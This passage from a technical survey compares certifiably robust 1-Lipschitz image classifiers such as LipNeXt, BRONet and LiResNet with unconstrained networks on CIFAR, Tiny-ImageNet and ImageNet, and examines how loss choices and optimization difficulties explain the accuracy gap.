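|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LiResNet | 51M | no | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 | history |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 98M | no | 36/255 | 47.3 | 35.3 | history |
| 2024 | LiResNet++ | 83M | yes | 36/255 | 49.0 | 38.3 | history |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86M | no | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 | recent |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86M | yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 | recent |
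| 2026 | LipNeXt | 1B | no | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 | current |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | current |
| 2023 | LiResNet | 51M | no | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 | history |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 1B | no | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 | current |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | current |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads in certified accuracy by 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at radius 36/255. The 8-point figure comes from comparing a network of two billion parameters with one of 51 million from three years earlier. The lead at 36/255 depends on which model LipNeXt is compared with. It is 3.6 points over BRONet when neither uses generated images, but only 0.5 points when BRONet does. BRONet with generated images also has slightly higher certified accuracy than the LipNeXt model with one billion parameters. LipNeXt's lead in clean accuracy is larger, at 7.7 points over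 BRONet without generated images and 4.7 points over BRONet with them.

### Compared with unconstrained networks

The closest recent reference on CIFAR-10 is a small ordinary network, the ResNet-18 in *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026). Trained on the original images alone, it averaged 92.95% clean accuracy over three runs. Larger ordinary networks do better. The wide residual network that Gouk and colleagues trained without a Lipschitz cap in 2018 reached 95.33% on CIFAR-10 and 78.30% on CIFAR-100.

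On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76% accuracy without extra data. The large version of ConvNeXt (Liu et al., 2022), a convolutional design that influenced LipNeXt, reaches 84.3%.

Pretraining on a larger dataset raises all of these figures. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) pretrained their Vision Transformer on about 300 million labelled images, then fine-tuned it on each dataset. Its largest version reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 94.6% on CIFAR-100 and 88.6% on ImageNet. Later networks have passed 90% on ImageNet, so the gap to the best networks of any kind is even larger.

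The table compares these networks with the best LipNeXt models trained without generated data, which reach accuracies of 85.0% on CIFAR-10, 57.4% on CIFAR-100 and 57.0% on ImageNet. The last column is LipNeXt's error rate divided by that of the unconstrained network.

| Dataset | Unconstrained network | Clean accuracy | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.95% | 8.0 | 2.1 |
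| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 95.3% | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, pretrained | 99.5% | 14.5 | 30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual network | 78.3% | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision Transformer, pretrained | 94.6% | 37.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76% | 19 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 27.3 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet | Vision Transformer, pretrained | 88.6% | 31.6 | 3.8 |

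The gap on Tiny-ImageNet is harder to estimate because the accuracy of networks trained from scratch varies a lot with the training recipe. An 18-layer residual network typically gets around 60 to 65%, which would put LipNeXt 15 to 20 points behind.

In 2021, Cayley reached 74.6% on CIFAR-10, 20.7 points below the same wide residual network. That gap has halved in five years. On CIFAR-100, the gap has shrunk from 35.0 to 20.9 points. Part of that reduction comes from comparing ever larger constrained networks with a fixed baseline. Ordinary networks trained from scratch have also improved since 2018, partly through better data augmentation.

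An unconstrained network trained for accuracy alone has almost no robustness. In Chiron and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of their ResNet-18 from 92.95% to 0.28% at radius 0.5. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, raised attacked accuracy to 61.88% but lowered clean accuracy to 86.99%, a drop of about six points without any Lipschitz constraint. LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 85.0% is only two points below that of the adversarially trained network, although LipNeXt has over twenty times as many parameters. LipNeXt also provides a proof of its robustness, which adversarial training does not.

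*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports results for a randomized design with a probabilistic guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the design reached 85.4% accuracy at radius zero and 44.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.75.

### More classes, larger gap?

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 best show how the gap depends on the number of classes, because both have 50,000 training images of the same size and the comparison uses the same types of network for each. Going from 10 classes to 100 doubles the accuracy gap, from 10.3 to 20.9 percentage points, but reduces the ratio of the 1-Lipschitz networks' error rate to that of unconstrained networks from 3.2 to 2.0.

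The difference in points and the ratio of error rates disagree because the unconstrained network makes many more errors on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it makes so few errors that a ten-point difference triples the error rate. On CIFAR-100 it already misclassifies over a fifth of the images, so the same difference would raise the error rate by a smaller factor. The difference in points is more useful for someone counting wrong predictions per thousand images.

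ImageNet does not clearly fit the pattern. It has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, but its gap in percentage points is smaller than CIFAR-100's if the reference is ResNet-50 and larger if it is ConvNeXt. ImageNet also has about 25 times as many training images, and they are far more detailed, so the number of classes may not be the only reason the gaps differ.

Hu and colleagues trained two LipNeXt models with the same billion-parameter design, one on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and one on all 1,000. They targeted radius 1 for both.

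| Classes | Clean | Certified at radius 1 | Share of correct predictions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 40.2% | 21.1% | 52% |

Any network would be more accurate with only 400 classes, so the 11.5-point difference in clean accuracy is, by itself, weak evidence about the constraint's effect. The last column is more informative because it covers only the images that the network classifies correctly. A smaller share of these has a sufficient margin when there are more classes, as expected, since it is more likely that another class will score close to the correct one.

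Having more classes may also slow down training. Hu, Zou and colleagues counted how often an image's highest-scoring wrong class changed from one pass through the training data to the next. During the first 100 passes, it changed for more than 30% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet but only about 10% in CIFAR-10. Their original loss mainly penalizes that one class, so each update can leave a different wrong class with the highest score. They therefore designed a loss that penalizes every wrong class at once, which LipNeXt also uses.

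The drop from clean to certified accuracy varies much less between datasets than the gap in clean accuracy does. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, the best LipNeXt models lose 11.8 points on CIFAR-10, 13.3 on CIFAR-100, 10.5 on Tiny-ImageNet and 15.8 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the drop and the clean accuracy gap are similar in size, and together they put certified accuracy 22 points below the clean accuracy of the wide residual network. On CIFAR-100 the total is 34 points, most of which comes from the gap in clean accuracy.

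### Parameters and computing time

Brau and colleagues chose not to rank the methods because the best choice depends on the available memory, computing budget, architecture and radius. The tables above combine results that differ in all four.

Parameter count is a poor predictor of accuracy across designs. On Tiny-ImageNet, SLL has 1.1 billion parameters and a clean accuracy of 32.1%, while a LipNeXt model with 64 million reaches 42.5%. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because an orthogonal matrix has fewer degrees of freedom than entries. A c × c orthogonal matrix has c² entries, but the condition QᵀQ = I imposes c(c + 1)/2 equations, which leaves c(c − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. Nearly all of LipNeXt's parameters are in such matrices, two in each of its 32 blocks. The largest LipNeXt model has 5,792 channels, so its orthogonal matrices have 2 × 32 × 5,792² ≈ 2.15 billion entries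 and about half as many degrees of freedom.

Training time gives a different picture. Hu and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, scaled to one machine with eight H100 processors.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86M | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 17.8 |

The billion-parameter LipNeXt model trains faster per pass than the 86-million-parameter BRONet. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which mainstream software handles only at higher precision. LiResNet occasionally produced numbers too large for the 16-bit format, so Hu and colleagues had to train it in 32-bit arithmetic. LipNeXt avoids both problems. Its lead on ImageNet seems to owe much less to extra computation when the models are compared by training time rather than parameter count.

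The older rows are also weak evidence about which layer is best. Cayley layers reached 74.6% on CIFAR-10 in a small network from 2021. When Lai and colleagues put them into the LiResNet architecture and added generated images and their own loss, clean accuracy rose to 86.7%. Seven kinds of layer all scored between 85.4% and 87.2% in that setting, although memory limits forced some of the networks to have fewer layers than others. Most of the spread in the CIFAR-10 table must therefore come from something other than the type of layer.

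### One model for each radius

The 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 on ImageNet come from different networks. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each test radius and set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. By the simple formula for a 1-Lipschitz network, this means a margin of 0.30 for the first network and 2.12 for the second. The larger margin lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, to 41.0% for the network trained for radius 1.

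The radius a model is tuned for can affect its certified accuracy more than the choice of method. Without generated data, BRONet certifies 37.6% of ImageNet images at radius 36/255 and 19.6% at 108/255 (about 0.42). The LipNeXt model tuned for radius 1 certifies 22.4% at that radius, which is more than twice as large. LipNeXt's size explains some of the difference, but BRONet's training also did not target radius 1. A fair comparison would show each method's full curve of clean against certified accuracy, but most papers report only one or two points on it.

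Chiron and colleagues trained several networks along such a curve for CIFAR-10. Their most loosely constrained Lipschitz network had a clean accuracy of 88.55%, higher than LipNeXt's, but certified only 0.77% of the images at 36/255.

### The 92.7% result

Training on generated images raises all the figures on the CIFAR datasets. With this extra data, the LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters reaches 88.2% clean and 79.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a model with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% and 81.7%. The 92.7% clean accuracy would bring a certified network level with Chiron and colleagues' unconstrained ResNet-18, although the ResNet-18 was trained without generated images and has only about 11 million parameters.

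The 92.7% comes from the preprint. The ICLR abstract repeats the claim of state-of-the-art accuracy on the CIFAR datasets without giving percentages for them. The number also looks odd beside its neighbours:

| LipNeXt with generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256M | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 256M | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
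| CIFAR-100, 512M | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

Doubling the number of parameters removed 38% of the errors on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 4% of those on clean CIFAR-100 images. At a perturbation radius of 72/255, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on both datasets.

The larger model's CIFAR-100 results are also irregular. Its accuracy falls by 8.4 points between radius zero and 36/255, then by 16.0 points over the next step of the same length. For the smaller LipNeXt and the seven networks that Lai and colleagues trained with generated data, the second drop is between 10.6 and 12.7 points. Neither figure is impossible, because a network can have an unusual distribution of margins, but it would be worth repeating the training run before treating the clean gap on CIFAR-10 as nearly closed. The 256-million-parameter model's 88.2% fits the other results much better. It is one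 point above BRONet's 87.2% with generated data and about seven points below the wide residual network, which used no generated data.

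## How much of the gap is a choice of loss?

Loss settings can change a 1-Lipschitz network's clean accuracy by tens of percentage points. On CIFAR-10, one design's clean accuracy ranged from 63% to 89% depending on a single scaling factor. The first part of that gain did not reduce certified accuracy, but the rest did.

### Any decision boundary is possible

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2022) argues that the 1-Lipschitz constraint does not limit which predictions a classifier can make. Part of the argument is the rescaling from the first section, which divides the scores by the Lipschitz constant and leaves every prediction unchanged. The paper also constructs a 1-Lipschitz function for any given decision boundary. For two classes, the score is the distance from the image to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an image cannot change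 this score by more than the length of the move, so the function is 1-Lipschitz. The score's absolute value is also the distance to the nearest change of prediction, so no function with the same predictions can certify larger radii.

With more than two classes, the function gives the predicted class a score equal to the image's distance from the decision boundary, and gives every other class zero. The margin then equals that distance, and the usual formula certifies a radius of 1/√2 of it, or about 71%. If the classes are a positive distance apart, a function of this kind classifies every image correctly.

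These results are about functions that a given architecture may not be able to represent. In a plain stack of linear layers and ReLUs, dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm and shrinking the biases to match gives every layer norm 1 without changing any prediction. Capping the norms therefore doesn't rule out any decision boundary that the original network could draw. This rescaling doesn't make the layers orthogonal, because the smaller singular values stay below 1. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that no approximation theorem covers the orthogonal networks they trained. MaxMin networks cannot express the N-function, but that doesn't settle whether they can draw every boundary, since a classifier only needs to rank the classes correctly.

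Rescaling does not improve robustness because it leaves every certified radius unchanged, as Chiron and colleagues point out. The argument also does not show that training will find a good boundary, or that the boundary will classify new images well.

### Why ordinary cross-entropy underfits

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If there are ten classes and the correct one leads all nine rivals by a margin m, the loss is

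ln(1 + 9e^(−m)).

An unconstrained network can bring the loss close to zero by enlarging its weights, which enlarges every margin. Béthune and colleagues proved that the network's Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as the loss approaches zero. When they trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, the largest spectral norm among its layers grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed around 99%.

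A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its margins this way. With a margin of 1, which certifies a radius of 0.71, its loss is still 1.46, compared with 2.30 for a network that gives all ten classes the same score. Multiplying the scores by 16 before the softmax reduces this loss to about 0.000001.

The size of the loss matters less than how the loss weights the images. During training, each image's gradient raises the score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class.

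| Margin | Loss | 1 − p | Loss, scores × 16 | 1 − p, scores × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (misclassified) | 2.48 | 0.92 | 5.40 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 2.12 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.77 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Without the factor of 16, the loss gradient from a misclassified image is only 4% larger than that from an image with a margin of 0.2, which is enough to certify a radius of 36/255. With the factor, it is 3.7 times as large. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore trains a 1-Lipschitz network to increase its average margin, even if the network then misclassifies a minority of difficult images.

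A small example shows how this can change which classifier is best. Suppose class A has 90% of its points at position 3 on a line and 10% at 1, while class B has 90% at 0 and 10% at 2. The classifier outputs one score, and a positive score means A. Two 1-Lipschitz candidates are the straight line f(x) = x − 1.5 and a zigzag with values −½, ½, −½ and ½ at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| | Straight line | Zigzag |
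|---|---|---|
| Misclassified points | 10% | none |
| Average margin, counted as negative for errors | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Cross-entropy, scores × 16 | 0.80 | 0.0003 |

Ordinary cross-entropy is lower for the line, which misclassifies both small groups, but after scaling it is lower for the zigzag, which makes no errors. Béthune and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained networks on two classes that each had a large cluster and a small one. With little scaling, the networks treated the small clusters as noise. They also proved that, as the scaling factor approaches zero, minimizing the loss amounts to maximizing the average margin. The resulting classifier can be barely better than chance even if the classes don't overlap.

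### Temperature and Lipschitz constant are interchangeable

The temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a temperature of 1/16 multiplies them by 16. Multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by 16 gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of up to 16. Training with L = 1 and temperature 1/16 is therefore the same problem as training with L = 16 and temperature 1, and the certified radii are the same. Multiplying all pixel values by 16 would have the same effect, so temperatures from different papers are comparable only if the images use the same scale.

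The two versions can still train differently, because scaling the loss's input also scales the gradients. Béthune and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever they halved the temperature.

They trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures, without data augmentation:

| Temperature | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 29.7% |
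| 2 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 30.4% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 29.3% |
| 1/2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 23.1% |
| 1/4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 13.1% |
| 1/8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 2.0% |

Lowering the temperature from 4 to ½ improved both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255. Below ½, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. Some of that fall came from the certified bound becoming looser, not from the network becoming less robust. At temperature 4, accuracy under attack at 36/255 was only 2.5 points above certified accuracy, but at ⅛ it was 22 points above. The evaluation used only one gradient-based attack, so a stronger one might narrow the difference.

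In another experiment, on small pictures of clothing, the temperature changed during training. One network started at temperature 1 and another at ¼, and both ended at ½. Their final accuracies on held-out images were 77.5% and 77.2%, and the two networks made the same prediction for 93.5% of those images. The final temperature apparently mattered much more than the starting temperature.

### One design at five Lipschitz constants

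Chiron and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 and varied L. Their network is a version of ResNet-18 with AOC convolutions, MaxMin activations, weighted shortcuts, and mean subtraction instead of batch normalization. They spread the permitted stretching evenly over 18 layers, so for L = 32 each layer can stretch distances by up to 21%. The table gives averages over three training runs on CIFAR-10.

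| L | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Share of correct predictions certified | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 89% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 79% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 55% | 3.19 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 36% | 6.39 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 1% | 25.6 |
| Unconstrained ResNet-18 | 93.0% | – | – | – |

At L = 1, the network is 30 points less accurate than the unconstrained network. Raising L to 4 removes 15 of those points and also improves certified accuracy, so the low accuracy at L = 1 is not a tradeoff for robustness. Raising L further to 128 removes another 10 points but loses nearly all certified accuracy at this radius, and a 4-point gap still remains.

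Those 4 points may not come from the Lipschitz constraint. The two kinds of network also differ in their activations, normalization and shortcut connections, and Chiron and colleagues trained the constrained networks for about 2,200 epochs and the unconstrained one for 100.

Changing L trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy, but other changes can improve the tradeoff itself. The network with L = 16 and the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt have similar clean accuracy (85.5% and 85.0%), but LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 47.2% for the L = 16 network. Rescaling LipNeXt's loss would therefore not give the same gains as rescaling the loss of a network that started with a poor setting.

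### Letting calibration choose L

Finding a good L by trial and error means training many networks. Chiron and colleagues propose Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), which adjusts L during a single training run. The goal is calibration, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are correct 80% of the time. At L = 1, their network was correct on 63% of the test images but had an average confidence of only 40%, and at L = 128 it was overconfident.

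A common way to correct a trained network's confidence is to find the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images. T is above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident. LiST sets aside a tenth of the training images and computes T after each pass through the rest. It then updates

L ← L/T.

L increases if the network is underconfident and decreases if it is overconfident. Once T reaches 1, L stays fixed, and training continues with the held-out images added to the training set.

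On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 34.7, and runs that started from values between 0.01 and 10 ended within 3% of each other. It settled at 25.0 on CIFAR-100 and 14.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. The shortcut of training once with L = 1, measuring T and setting L to 1/T gives only 1.85. The network trained with L = 1 has learned a different, less accurate classifier, and correcting its confidence doesn't show how a less constrained network would behave.

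LiST reached 86.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 34.5% certified accuracy at 36/255. The certified figure is uncertain because a second table in the same paper gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting. Both values are far below the 62.1% of the network with L = 4. Choosing L by calibration is reasonable for someone who needs trustworthy probabilities, but it doesn't find the L with the best certificates.

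Adding an offset to the loss changes the balance between clean and certified accuracy. With an offset of 3, LiST reached 76.9% clean and 63.1% certified accuracy, close to the results for L = 4. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the network with L = 4.

### Networks tuned for accuracy alone

If certified accuracy doesn't matter, networks built from orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers can come close to ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. By tuning the loss, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% with a convolutional network that had only 0.4 million parameters and no shortcuts, batch normalization or dropout. They also fitted random labels with a small fully connected network. They conclude that 1-Lipschitz networks are as accurate as ordinary ones, but 88.2% is about seven points below the wide residual network from the previous section.

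In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, Boissin and colleagues trained one AOC network for accuracy and one for robustness on each of two datasets:

| Dataset | Trained for | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 2.3M | 91.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | robustness | 41.3M | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| ImageNet | accuracy | 53.1M | 68.2% | 0% |
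| ImageNet | robustness | 53.1M | 42.1% | 26.3% |

The accuracy-tuned networks used a loss based on cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the score vector but not its magnitude. The loss therefore doesn't penalize small scores or push the network to produce large margins.

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy-tuned network is 1.5 points behind Chiron and colleagues' unconstrained ResNet-18. On ImageNet, it is about 8 points behind ResNet-50, so a substantial gap remains even when the network isn't trained for margin. Boissin and colleagues didn't tune the training heavily and ran it on two consumer graphics cards, so a better training recipe might reduce that gap.

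The networks in each pair also have different architectures, so Boissin and colleagues swapped them on CIFAR-10. The architecture designed for robustness reached only 85% accuracy when trained for accuracy, with nothing certified. The architecture designed for accuracy fell to 71% when trained for robustness, with 47% certified. Changing the training goal therefore shifted clean accuracy by 11 points for the first architecture and 20 for the second. Between the two networks trained for accuracy, the choice of architecture accounts for about 6 points.

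These networks can be more robust than ordinary ones even when their certified accuracy is zero. Chiron and colleagues' network with L = 128 had almost no certified accuracy at radius 36/255, but it still classified about a third of the images correctly under AutoAttack at radius 0.5.

### Losses that demand a margin

A low temperature helps a network fit difficult images, but it also stops the loss from pushing an image's margin higher once the image is safely on the correct side of the decision boundary. Several other losses keep pushing the margin up to a chosen value. The simplest is the hinge loss, max(0, ξ − margin), which is zero once the margin reaches ξ.

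Prach and Lampert's loss is a smooth version of the hinge loss. It subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature T and applies cross-entropy. With nine equal rivals, the loss is

ln(1 + 9e^((ξ − m)/T)).

With the offset ξ, an image with a margin of ξ has the same loss as a tie has without it. The temperature T determines how quickly the loss falls as the margin grows beyond ξ. As T approaches zero, T times this loss approaches the hinge loss. The robust AOC networks used an offset of 2.12 and a temperature of ⅛.

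GloRo, by Leino and colleagues, derives the margin from a target radius. It adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus the most that the runner-up could gain on the correct class under a perturbation of that radius. To get a low loss, the network must score the correct class above this artificial one, which means certifying the image at the target radius. EMMA, the loss that Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced with LiResNet, instead raises the scores of all the wrong classes by amounts that change during training. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so raising every wrong class by the same fixed amount would have the same effect as subtracting that amount from the correct class.

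Certificate regularization, by Singla and colleagues, rewards margin directly by subtracting γ · max(margin, 0) from the cross-entropy, where γ sets the size of the reward. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai and colleagues identify two problems with this term. Its gradient jumps from zero to γ when an image crosses the decision boundary, so the term does nothing to correct misclassified images. It can also dominate the gradient, because it rewards further increases in margin at the same rate whether an image already has a large margin or has barely crossed the boundary.

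Their own loss, logit annealing, reduces the weight of images that already have a large margin:

−T(1 − p)^β ln p,

where p is the correct class's probability after applying the offset and temperature. With β = 2, for example, the extra factor is 0.25 for an image with p = 0.5 but only 0.01 for one with p = 0.9. The network can then devote more of its capacity to the other images.

Lai and colleagues support this design with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the average margin loss over the training images. The bound is the probability of error minus a term that gets smaller as the network's capacity decreases. They cap the capacity at L/τ times the average length of an image, where τ is the desired margin. A typical CIFAR image has a length of about 30, so with L = 1 and τ = 0.2 the cap is around 150. The margin loss always lies between 0 and 1, so at realistic values the theorem doesn't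 rule out any training result, and the case for logit annealing depends on experiments.

In those experiments, logit annealing spread the margins more evenly than certificate regularization. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization raised the variance of the radii by 37%, compared with 9% for logit annealing, so more of its gain went to images already far from the boundary.

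The table shows accuracy without and with logit annealing, in percent. Lai and colleagues trained the LiResNet models with additional generated data.

| Network | Dataset | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 81.0 → 81.6 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| BRONet | CIFAR-100 | 53.6 → 54.3 | 40.2 → 40.2 | 19.2 → 20.3 |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 48.8 → 49.3 | 36.4 → 37.6 | 17.5 → 19.6 |
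| LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 87.0 → 86.7 | 78.1 → 78.1 | 53.1 → 54.2 |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-100 | 61.0 → 61.1 | 48.4 → 48.9 | 26.5 → 27.6 |
| LiResNet | ImageNet | 50.9 → 51.0 | 38.4 → 39.4 | 18.9 → 20.6 |

The largest gains are about two points, at the largest radius on ImageNet. Clean accuracy changes by less than one point in every row. These networks were already trained with losses designed to produce margins, so refining the loss recovers very little of their gap to unconstrained networks.

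## Is the gap caused by difficult optimization?

A 1-Lipschitz function exists for every decision boundary, but training may fail to find a good one. Gradients may shrink as they pass back through the layers until the early layers hardly learn. Training may also start at a point from which small updates can't reach the best orthogonal convolutions. Or each update may simply take so long that researchers stop training too early. Certified accuracies in this section are for radius 36/255 unless stated otherwise.

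### Vanishing gradients

A layer whose spectral norm is capped at 1 can be orthogonal, so the best network with capped layers must fit the training objective at least as well as the best network with orthogonal layers. In practice, training often fails to find that best network. Li and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with spectral normalization and with their orthogonal BCOP layers. Spectral normalization gave 67.5% clean and 53.6% certified accuracy, while BCOP gave 72.2% and 58.3%.

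Test accuracy also depends on generalization, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that training was at fault. Their second task, estimating the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, tests training more directly because the objective is to make the estimate as large as possible. With MaxMin activations, spectral normalization reached 7.39 and BCOP reached 9.91. The spectrally normalized network could have represented the better solution, but its estimate after training was about a quarter lower.

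After training, many singular values in the examined spectrally normalized layer were close to zero. The normalization is partly responsible. If an update leaves a layer with singular values of 2 and 1, dividing by the spectral norm turns them into 1 and 0.5, although the nearest matrix with spectral norm at most 1 has singular values of 1 and 1. Each time the largest value grows, the division reduces the others, and gradients shrink in those directions.

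Orthogonal layers with MaxMin activations don't cause vanishing gradients, because neither shrinks gradients as ReLU does. Yet the BCOP network's clean accuracy was about 21 points below that of the unconstrained ResNet-18 from earlier sections. The two networks differ in size and design, but vanishing gradients cannot account for any of the accuracy gap.

### Pieces that small updates cannot connect

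Orthogonal convolutions have another problem. Li and colleagues proved that the set of all orthogonal convolutions of a given size consists of separate pieces, with no continuous path between them. An optimizer that takes small steps stays in the piece where it started.

In the simplest case, with one channel, there are six orthogonal kernels three pixels wide, each with a single entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Each is isolated from the others. Changing gradually from the kernel that leaves the image in place to one that shifts it by one pixel would mean passing through kernels such as (½, ½), which blur the image and are not orthogonal.

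With more channels, BCOP's building blocks explain the count. Each two-pixel block leaves one part of the channel space in place and moves the rest by one pixel. The number of dimensions that stay is a whole number, so it cannot change gradually. For one-dimensional kernels of width K with n channels, there are K − 1 such blocks, and the total number of dimensions that stay can be anything from 0 to (K − 1)n. The orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels can also have determinant 1 or −1, which doubles the number of pieces to

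2(K − 1)n + 2.

For K = 3, this gives 6 pieces with one channel, as above, and 258 with 64 channels. For two-dimensional 2 × 2 kernels, Li and colleagues proved that there are at least 2(n + 1)² pieces, or 8,450 for 64 channels.

BCOP avoids the problem by doubling the number of channels. If a block with n channels keeps r dimensions in place, a block with 2n channels can do the same on the first n channels and keep another n − r dimensions in place among the extra ones. The total is then always n, so a single piece with 2n channels contains a copy of every BCOP convolution with n channels. BCOP therefore always keeps half of the dimensions in place, and training never has to change that number. Doubling the channels takes four times as many parameters.

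LipNeXt illustrates how much a poorly chosen component can reduce accuracy. Its fixed shift moves a set share of the channels, and training cannot change that share. Hu and colleagues compared three settings on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 85.0% when a quarter of the channels moved, 79.0% when all of them moved and 62.2% when none did. The lowest result is unsurprising because that network could not combine information from different pixels. Hu and colleagues suspect that moving every channel erases information about position. Researchers can find a good share by trying a few values.

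Layers that are not exactly orthogonal, such as AOL and CPL, can move between the pieces because their singular values can pass through zero. If the separation were a major cause of the accuracy gap, these layers should clearly outperform orthogonal ones.

### Seven layers with equal training time

Prach and colleagues compared seven layer types in the same convolutional architecture, with the same loss and optimizer. They trained networks of four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU. Because they fixed the training time instead of the number of epochs, larger networks and those with slower layers trained on each image fewer times. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random choices of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy on held-out images.

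The table shows the size with the highest certified accuracy for each layer after 24 hours. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 76.9 / 66.3 | 47.3 / 34.9 | 32.1 / 21.2 |
| CPL | 76.8 / 65.2 | 45.2 / 33.2 | 29.8 / 20.3 |
| LOT | 76.6 / 64.6 | 45.2 / 32.5 | 32.5 / 21.9 |
| SLL | 75.3 / 62.8 | 42.8 / 30.5 | 27.9 / 18.8 |
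| AOL | 73.7 / 61.5 | 44.3 / 31.4 | 30.3 / 21.0 |
| BCOP | 74.6 / 61.5 | 43.7 / 31.2 | 27.6 / 17.2 |
| Cayley | 74.2 / 61.1 | 43.9 / 30.5 | 29.6 / 19.5 |

SOC had the highest certified accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, by 1.1 and 1.7 points, and LOT led by 0.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger ImageNet photographs, CPL was first with 82.4%, followed by BCOP with 80.1%. Differences this small could be partly due to luck in the random search.

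The best and worst layers on CIFAR-10 differ by 3.2 points in clean accuracy, but the best is still 16 points below the unconstrained ResNet-18. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) took the layers' similar results as a sign of a barrier more fundamental than the choice of layer.

The comparison also weakens two of the explanations above. AOL, CPL and SLL can shrink gradients, but Prach and colleagues found no evidence that this hurt their performance. In trained networks, these layers usually end up nearly orthogonal anyway. Slow layers also did not do worse for lack of epochs, since SOC and LOT are among both the slowest and the most accurate. However, the largest networks, which completed fewer epochs in the same 24 hours, usually did worse than the second-largest.

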